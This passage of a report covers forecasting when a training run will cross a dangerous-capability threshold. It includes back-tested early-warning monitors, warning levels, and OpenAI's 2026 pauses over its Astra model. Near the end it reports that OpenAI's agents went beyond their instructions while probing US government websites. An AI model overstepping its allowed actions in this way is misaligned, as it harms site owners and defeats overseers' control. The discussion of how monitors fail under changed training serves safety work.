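*m* is the patient's underlying level, *h₀* is the baseline risk over time, and *α* is how strongly the level affects the risk. *Predicting Biologic Therapy Outcome of Patients With Spondyloarthritis* (2021) explains that the model links the risk to the true, unobserved path rather than to the noisy readings. In a training run, the event could be the first time a checkpoint completes an entire simulated cyberattack without help, with *m* as the checkpoint's skill on shorter tasks.

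Some practices carry over directly. Doctors update the prediction after each new measurement, and developers can do the same. *Dynamic Prediction of an Event Using Multiple Longitudinal Markers* (2025) also averages the predictions of several joint models, as a developer can average over curves. Barrett and Su (2017), in *Dynamic predictions using flexible joint models of longitudinal and time-to-event data*, fit each patient's path with a flexible curve instead of a fixed shape. Such a curve can follow an uneven trajectory but gives little guidance far beyond the last measurement.

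Estimating *α* requires many cases in which the event happened and many in which it didn't. Hospitals have records of hundreds of patients, but a developer may have only one large run and no events. Howe's early-warning experiments could measure how often forecasts were right only because the models were small enough to train dozens of times.

Some training runs may never produce a given skill, however long they continue. Joint models can allow for this by using a cure-rate model, which assumes that some share of the population will never experience the event. *Bayesian joint modelling of longitudinal and time to event data*, a review of the field, describes these models and notes that analysts can take their priors from earlier studies. A developer with a single run would have to take nearly everything in such a model from the prior, including the share of runs that never cross, the basic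 risk and *α*. The simpler method, simulating when the score crosses its threshold, needs fewer assumptions, and later checkpoints can prove it wrong.

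## Testing the forecast and setting the warning level

The forecast for the invented run gives a 2% chance of a crossing by 8 trillion tokens and a 26% chance by 12 trillion. The outcome of this one run will not show whether 26% was a good estimate. To find out, the developer has to make the same kind of forecast for many runs whose outcomes it already knows. It also has to decide how high a probability, or a test score, should trigger action.

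### Forecasting runs that have already finished

In a back-test, the developer takes a finished run, hides the later checkpoints and forecasts their scores from the earlier ones. The developer would give the growth model only the scores at 1, 2 and 4 trillion tokens, obtain its two probabilities, and then look up when the score actually reached 50%.

The hidden scores must not influence the forecast. The average slope and the spread of slopes have to come from other runs, so the developer has to refit the model for each run in the test. Some leaks are easy to overlook. If the developer estimated task difficulty partly from the hidden checkpoints, or chose the logistic curve because it fits complete runs best, the forecast will look more accurate in the back-test than it would be in real use. Howe guards against this by publishing each forecasting rule before training the runs that will test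 it.

To score lead time, Howe allows one alarm per run, gives a late alarm a lead of zero, and counts a run that crosses the threshold without any alarm as a miss.

Measuring the false-alarm rate requires runs in which the event never happens, and a run that stops too early is a poor example. The best estimate for the invented skill's crossing is 16 trillion tokens. A warning in a run that ends at 12 trillion would count as a false alarm even though it was right about where the skill was heading. Howe therefore separates runs that ended too early from blocked runs, which cannot develop the skill however long they last.

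Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true date. A 90% interval should contain it nine times in ten, but the developer should also report the interval's width, since an interval that spans the whole run always contains the date. Howe sets the width by split-conformal calibration. The developer forecasts some finished runs, sorts the errors by size and makes the interval wide enough to include the required share of them, with a small correction for the number of runs. A 90% interval needs at least nine such runs, so ten seeds of one small model are barely enough, and a 95% interval needs at least 19.

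The usual measure for the two probabilities is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for a crossing, 0 for none), so lower is better. If a run crosses by 12 trillion tokens, the single line's forecast of 26% scores 0.55, while the 51% from averaging four curves scores 0.24. If the run doesn't cross by then, they score 0.07 and 0.26. Deciding which method to trust requires averaging the scores over many runs.

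### Why a high correlation is not enough

Suppose four finished runs crossed the threshold at 7, 9, 11 and 14 trillion tokens, and the forecasts were 10, 12, 14 and 17 trillion. The rank correlation is 1 because the order is right, yet every forecast was 3 trillion tokens too late. Correlation also doesn't measure how early the warning came. Someone who watches each score climb from 49% to 50% can rank the runs perfectly but will have no time to act.

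Howe's main experiment produced this problem in real networks. The 30 small models that differed only in their seed were two-layer transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained on the same artificial language. The skill was induction, which means copying a repeated pattern. A model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts B when A appears again. To do that, it has to find a place where A was the previous token, so a component that records what came just before each position, called a previous-token head, has to form first.

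Howe raised the alarm when a score for this component reached 0.10, and counted induction as present once repetition lowered the loss by at least 2 in two tests in a row. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, depending on the seed. The alarms came 825 to 1,125 steps earlier, with a median of 975. Alarm times and appearance times had a rank correlation of 0.977 (95% interval 0.911 to 0.995).

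A rule based on training loss reached the same correlation, 0.977, when Howe chose its cut-off with hindsight. Its median lead time was 50 steps, and its worst alarm came 25 steps after the event. Howe had planned to compare the rules by correlation alone but reported that this comparison failed, and now gives both correlation and lead time.

In the same runs, a sensitive test would show copying improving slightly before it jumped, but the timing of that early improvement was unrelated to the timing of the jump (a correlation of −0.03). Growth models forecast from this kind of early improvement in scores, so the result is a good reason to back-test them before relying on them. It doesn't rule out forecasting from scores, because it concerns one skill whose arrival times varied little.

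The small variation also makes a simple forecast hard to beat. A forecast of step 6,525 for every seed would have been off by at most 875 steps. In *Predicting the formation of induction heads* (2025), Aoyama and Wilcox use the batch size, the length of text the model processes at once and statistics on pairs of tokens to predict when induction will arrive. Their prediction can be made before training starts, but it is the same for every seed. Howe's alarm comes much later and predicts the step for the individual run. With their width set from 15 runs, Howe's 90% intervals were typically 300 steps wide and contained the true step in all 15 other runs.

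### Blocked runs

To count false alarms, Howe built two kinds of blocked run. Ten used the same language without any repetition, so copying would not have improved the model's predictions. Five used a model with only one layer, which is too few for induction. None of the 15 runs set off the alarm.

Howe had expected the previous-token head to form in some of the runs with nothing to copy. It didn't, because in this simple language the head was useful only for copying. Howe then designed a language in which the previous token also helped to predict the next one directly. The head formed in every run, including ten in which induction could not develop. The simple alarm went off in all ten, between steps 650 and 4,400.

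The early improvement in copying was not reliable by itself either, and gave false alarms in two of ten cases. A rule that required both signals at the same test gave no false alarms in either language. It also perfectly ranked the ten unblocked runs in the new language, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

Across all the experiments, the combined rule gave no false alarms in 33 blocked runs. This result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, a developer would need 59 blocked runs without a false alarm.

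A growth model that uses scores on other skills to forecast a dangerous one needs a similar test. The developer could train small models on data with no virology texts but plenty of other biology. Scores on ordinary biology would rise, and the growth model would raise its virology forecast in response. If it then predicted a crossing that did not happen, the developer would know that it relied too heavily on the other skills.

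### Blind tests and the proportional gap

Howe then froze the rule completely and applied it to new kinds of run. In one test, the network was wider and the text contained less repetition. In another, the language was new. The forecast was always that induction would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm.

| Change | Rule | Intervals containing the true date |
|---|---|---|
| Wider network, less repetition | Fixed gap | 10 of 10 |
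| New language | Fixed gap | 9 of 10 |
| New learning rate | Proportional gap | 5 of 5 |

The fixed gap survived the first two changes only because neither altered the overall pace of training much. When Howe halved the learning rate, the gap between alarm and event became 2.27 times as long. Halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. In 80 runs, though, the alarm came after a fairly steady fraction of the time to the event, with a median of 0.843 and a range from 0.739 to 0.898. This gives

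event time ≈ 1.19 × alarm time

Howe found this pattern after seeing the data, so it needed a separate blind test. The new rule predicted that the event would occur at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm time, and it was right for all five runs at a learning rate Howe had not used before.

Five successes are weak evidence, since an interval that is right only 70% of the time would still be right all five times with 17% probability. The proportional rule also gives a much wider interval than the fixed rule. If the alarm comes at step 5,500, the interval runs from step 6,105 to step 7,480, a width of 1,375 steps compared with 300. The arrival times of all 30 original runs fell within a span of 1,750 steps, so the proportional rule is of little use for telling one seed from another. It is useful for adjusting the forecast to a new pace of training.

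A proportional gap may also leave too little time for an assessment. If a hazardous skill followed the same rule and crossed its threshold at 9 trillion tokens, the alarm would come at about 7.6 trillion, leaving 1.4 trillion. During a two-week assessment, a 12-trillion-token run on Olmo 3's schedule would cover more than twice that many tokens.

### Larger models and changed recipes

Howe also examined public checkpoints, where the precursor appeared before induction in three model families. In the original OLMo, the previous-token head was present at 8 billion tokens and induction by 12 billion. In OLMo 2, the head was present at 1 billion tokens, when the model could not yet copy, and induction by 21 billion. These checkpoints are too far apart to estimate the real lead time well. The five Pythia models in the study all acquired induction at about 2.1 billion tokens, as expected under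 Aoyama and Wilcox's approach, because the models share a batch size and text length. With only one run per setting, they can't be used to test whether the precursor predicts differences between seeds.

The other half of the study shows that a monitor can do very well in a back-test and still fail when training conditions change. It uses 466 runs that show grokking, the long delay between memorising training examples and solving new ones. One monitor combined several signals. On runs like those it had learned from, its median lead was 10,400 steps, 60% of the delay, with no false alarms on blocked runs. That lead collapsed when Howe changed how the networks trained. The change disrupted the same signals that had prevented false alarms. A cruder signal kept a lead of 4,400 to 16,400 steps but was more prone to false alarms.

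A different monitor had shown a lead time of 34,200 steps in validation, but it gave false alarms on fresh runs, and it was mostly detecting which runs Howe had altered. In one collection of runs, no monitor could keep false alarms to 5%, because blocked runs appeared to make more progress than successful runs did before their breakthrough.

These lessons about testing probably apply more widely than the forecasting rule, which Howe tried on only one harmless skill in tiny networks. The rule also requires knowing a precursor in advance, and Apollo Research's experience with scheming suggests that guessing one is unreliable. Howe acknowledges that a frontier developer has one run and no blocked counterpart, and thinks a library of blocked runs is the part of the work that developers could adopt most easily.

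### Setting the warning level

A warning level is the score at which the developer acts. It has to be below the danger threshold because the skill may keep growing while people test, deliberate and build safeguards.

Suppose the invented run has reached 4 trillion tokens and the next test is at 8 trillion. Suppose also that a full assessment takes two weeks and the whole run takes 56 days, as Olmo 3's did. If training continues during the assessment, it covers another 3 trillion tokens before the result arrives. A developer that does nothing now will therefore have its next chance to act at 11 trillion tokens.

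From 4 to 11 trillion is 1.46 doublings. At 0.549 per doubling, the skill should gain 0.80 in log-odds, and the fitted line has a standard error of 0.34 at that point. On the log-odds scale, where the 50% threshold is 0, the warning level is then

threshold − expected growth − margin for error = 0 − 0.80 − 0.34*z*

The number *z* depends on the costs. Let *M* be the cost of missing a crossing and *S* the cost of stopping needlessly. If the chance of a crossing before the next opportunity to act is *P*, stopping is the cheaper choice when

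*P* × *M* > (1 − *P*) × *S*, or *P* > *S*/(*S* + *M*)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a needless stop, the developer should act once *P* exceeds 10%. For a normal distribution, this corresponds to a *z* of 1.28, and the warning level is −1.23, or a score of 23%.

| Cost of a miss ÷ cost of a needless stop | Act when *P* exceeds | Warning level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 31% |
| 3 | 25% | 26% |
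| 9 | 10% | 23% |
| 99 | 1% | 17% |

The hypothetical checkpoint scored 25%, so the developer should act if a miss is at least nine times as bad as a false alarm, but not if it is only three times as bad. The 19% chance of a crossing by 11 trillion tokens leads to the same decisions. The chance of a crossing by the next test is only 2%, but the developer should use that figure only if it could test and respond instantly.

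Testing at 6 trillion tokens instead of 8 would bring the next chance to act forward to 9 trillion. The chance of a crossing by then is 6%, and with the two errors weighted nine to one, the warning level rises to 26%. The developer could then carry on past 4 trillion tokens. Cutting the response time from 3 trillion tokens to 1 trillion, perhaps by preparing safeguards in advance, would have the same effect. Using 800 tasks per checkpoint would also let the developer carry on, because it would halve the standard error and raise the warning level to about 27% on the original schedule.

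Measurement error also causes some false alarms and missed warnings. On 200 tasks, a checkpoint with a true success rate of 18% would reach the 23% warning level about 4% of the time, and one with a true rate of 28% would fall short of it about 5% of the time. Frequent testing increases the number of false alarms, as it does false crossings, so the developer should count them per run, as Howe does.

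Nobody can measure the harm of a missed crossing precisely, but a rough estimate is enough. In the table, treating a miss as 99 times as bad as a needless stop, rather than 9 times, lowers the warning level by only six percentage points. The shape of the curve matters more. If log-odds grow steadily with tokens rather than with their logarithm, the expected gain between 4 and 11 trillion tokens is 2.48, and the warning level is 8% before any margin for error. Averaged over the four curves, the chance of a crossing is already 24% by 8 trillion tokens. A developer that takes all four curves seriously should therefore act at 4 trillion if it considers a miss more than about three times as bad as a needless stop.

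The developer can respond to a warning without stopping the whole run, for example by adding an extra test. A test disrupts training much less than a pause, so the developer can set a lower warning level for it. The developer can then apply the complete set of rules to its finished and blocked runs, and count how often each response would have come in time and how often it would have been unnecessary.

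### How far testing can lag behind danger

Bova and colleagues model what happens when a developer relies on tests without any forecast. They measure danger on a single scale. The developer's estimate is the highest level that any test has demonstrated, so it can be too low but never too high. If the system's true level is *y*, the threshold is *y\** and the tests have a constant sensitivity *k* above the threshold, then

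P(crossing detected) = 1 − exp(−*k*(*y* − *y\**))

In this model, the probability of detection is zero at the moment of crossing, when *y* equals *y\**. Detection therefore always comes after the crossing, and better tests only shorten the delay. Suppose the scale is log-odds, *k* is 2 and the skill grows by 0.549 per doubling of training tokens. If the skill crosses the threshold at 8 trillion tokens, there is an even chance that nobody will have noticed by 12.4 trillion, after the hypothetical run has ended.

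The delay comes from defining the estimate as what the tests have already demonstrated. A growth model can give an earlier warning because it also uses partial success below the threshold. Unlike the estimate in Bova and colleagues' model, though, a forecast can produce a false alarm.

In their simulations, uncertainty about how capabilities will grow and competition between companies both make testing less effective. They recommend dividing investment between tests close to the current estimate of danger and tests for more severe dangers. A developer that builds only the first kind can track steady progress but may not discover a severe capability until long after it appears.

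### What the rules require

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) promised to test for dangerous capabilities before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had more than doubled. Within a run that keeps the same model and methods, compute doubles when tokens do, so the invented schedule of 1, 2, 4 and 8 trillion tokens roughly follows this rule. OpenAI also said it would forecast risks in order to gain lead time for safety and security work.

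Testing each time the token count doubles suits a skill whose log-odds grow with the logarithm of tokens, because the log-odds rise by the same amount between consecutive tests. This schedule is risky if the log-odds grow linearly with tokens instead. The invented score would then rise from 25% to 59% between the tests at 4 and 8 trillion tokens, and the skill would pass the threshold without a test to detect it at the time.

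The main text of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced the early version, sets no fixed interval between tests. Every covered model goes through automated tests before deployment. If OpenAI's "forecasts and threat models" suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, the company will also choose a checkpoint to assess during development. It will start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision.

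Forecasts thus officially help decide when to test, but the main text does not require a particular method, a lead time or a record of past accuracy. The automated tests have "indicative thresholds", which are scores set in advance that suggest a model may have reached a dangerous level. These thresholds resemble the warning level above, but the framework does not describe how to adjust them for growth between tests.

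OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company intends to meet California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It also allows flexible timing, since risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", including during development. OpenAI is stricter about doubt, and has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence.

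Such a policy amounts to a low warning level, but how low depends on what counts as ruling out a crossing. If the developer in the example required 95% intervals, it could not rule out a crossing from about 8 trillion tokens on, where the forecast interval begins. A smaller test would make the interval begin earlier, so the policy gives the developer a reason to measure precisely.

### OpenAI's warning and pauses in 2026

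OpenAI applied its policy on doubt in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the company's Critical cyber threshold. It announced this on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), having reached the conclusion the night before based on internal tests "over the past few days" and expert judgement. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to all of the model's work as an agent, including during training.

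Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in RL training on the latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned RL run was still on hold. The notice attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face break-in and the early evidence about Astra. A later post places the two-week pause after the break-in.

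OpenAI also described a rule for its monitoring system that treats a miss as much worse than a needless stop. It expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. That rule applies to a model's behaviour during a task, and stopping one task causes little disruption. Pausing a frontier training run is far more disruptive, so accepting needless stops to avoid misses would not necessarily be justified there.

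OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model to do so. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but the answers might have leaked into its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. The large RL run had restarted on 28 August, four days before publication.

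Getting from "cannot rule out" to a firm conclusion took 25 days. That is much longer than the two weeks assumed in the example, and nearly half of a training run on Olmo 3's schedule. If training continued throughout such an assessment, the warning level would have to be even lower. Tightening controls while the question is still open, as OpenAI did, avoids some of this problem.

OpenAI paused training again on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Associated Press). It said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. Three days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety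 documentation before continuing any frontier RL run.

OpenAI's notices cite test results, expert judgement and incidents as the basis for these decisions. Neither the notices nor the Associated Press report mentions a forecast of when Astra would reach the threshold, though the company may have made such forecasts privately. The public warning in August was that Astra might already have crossed the threshold.
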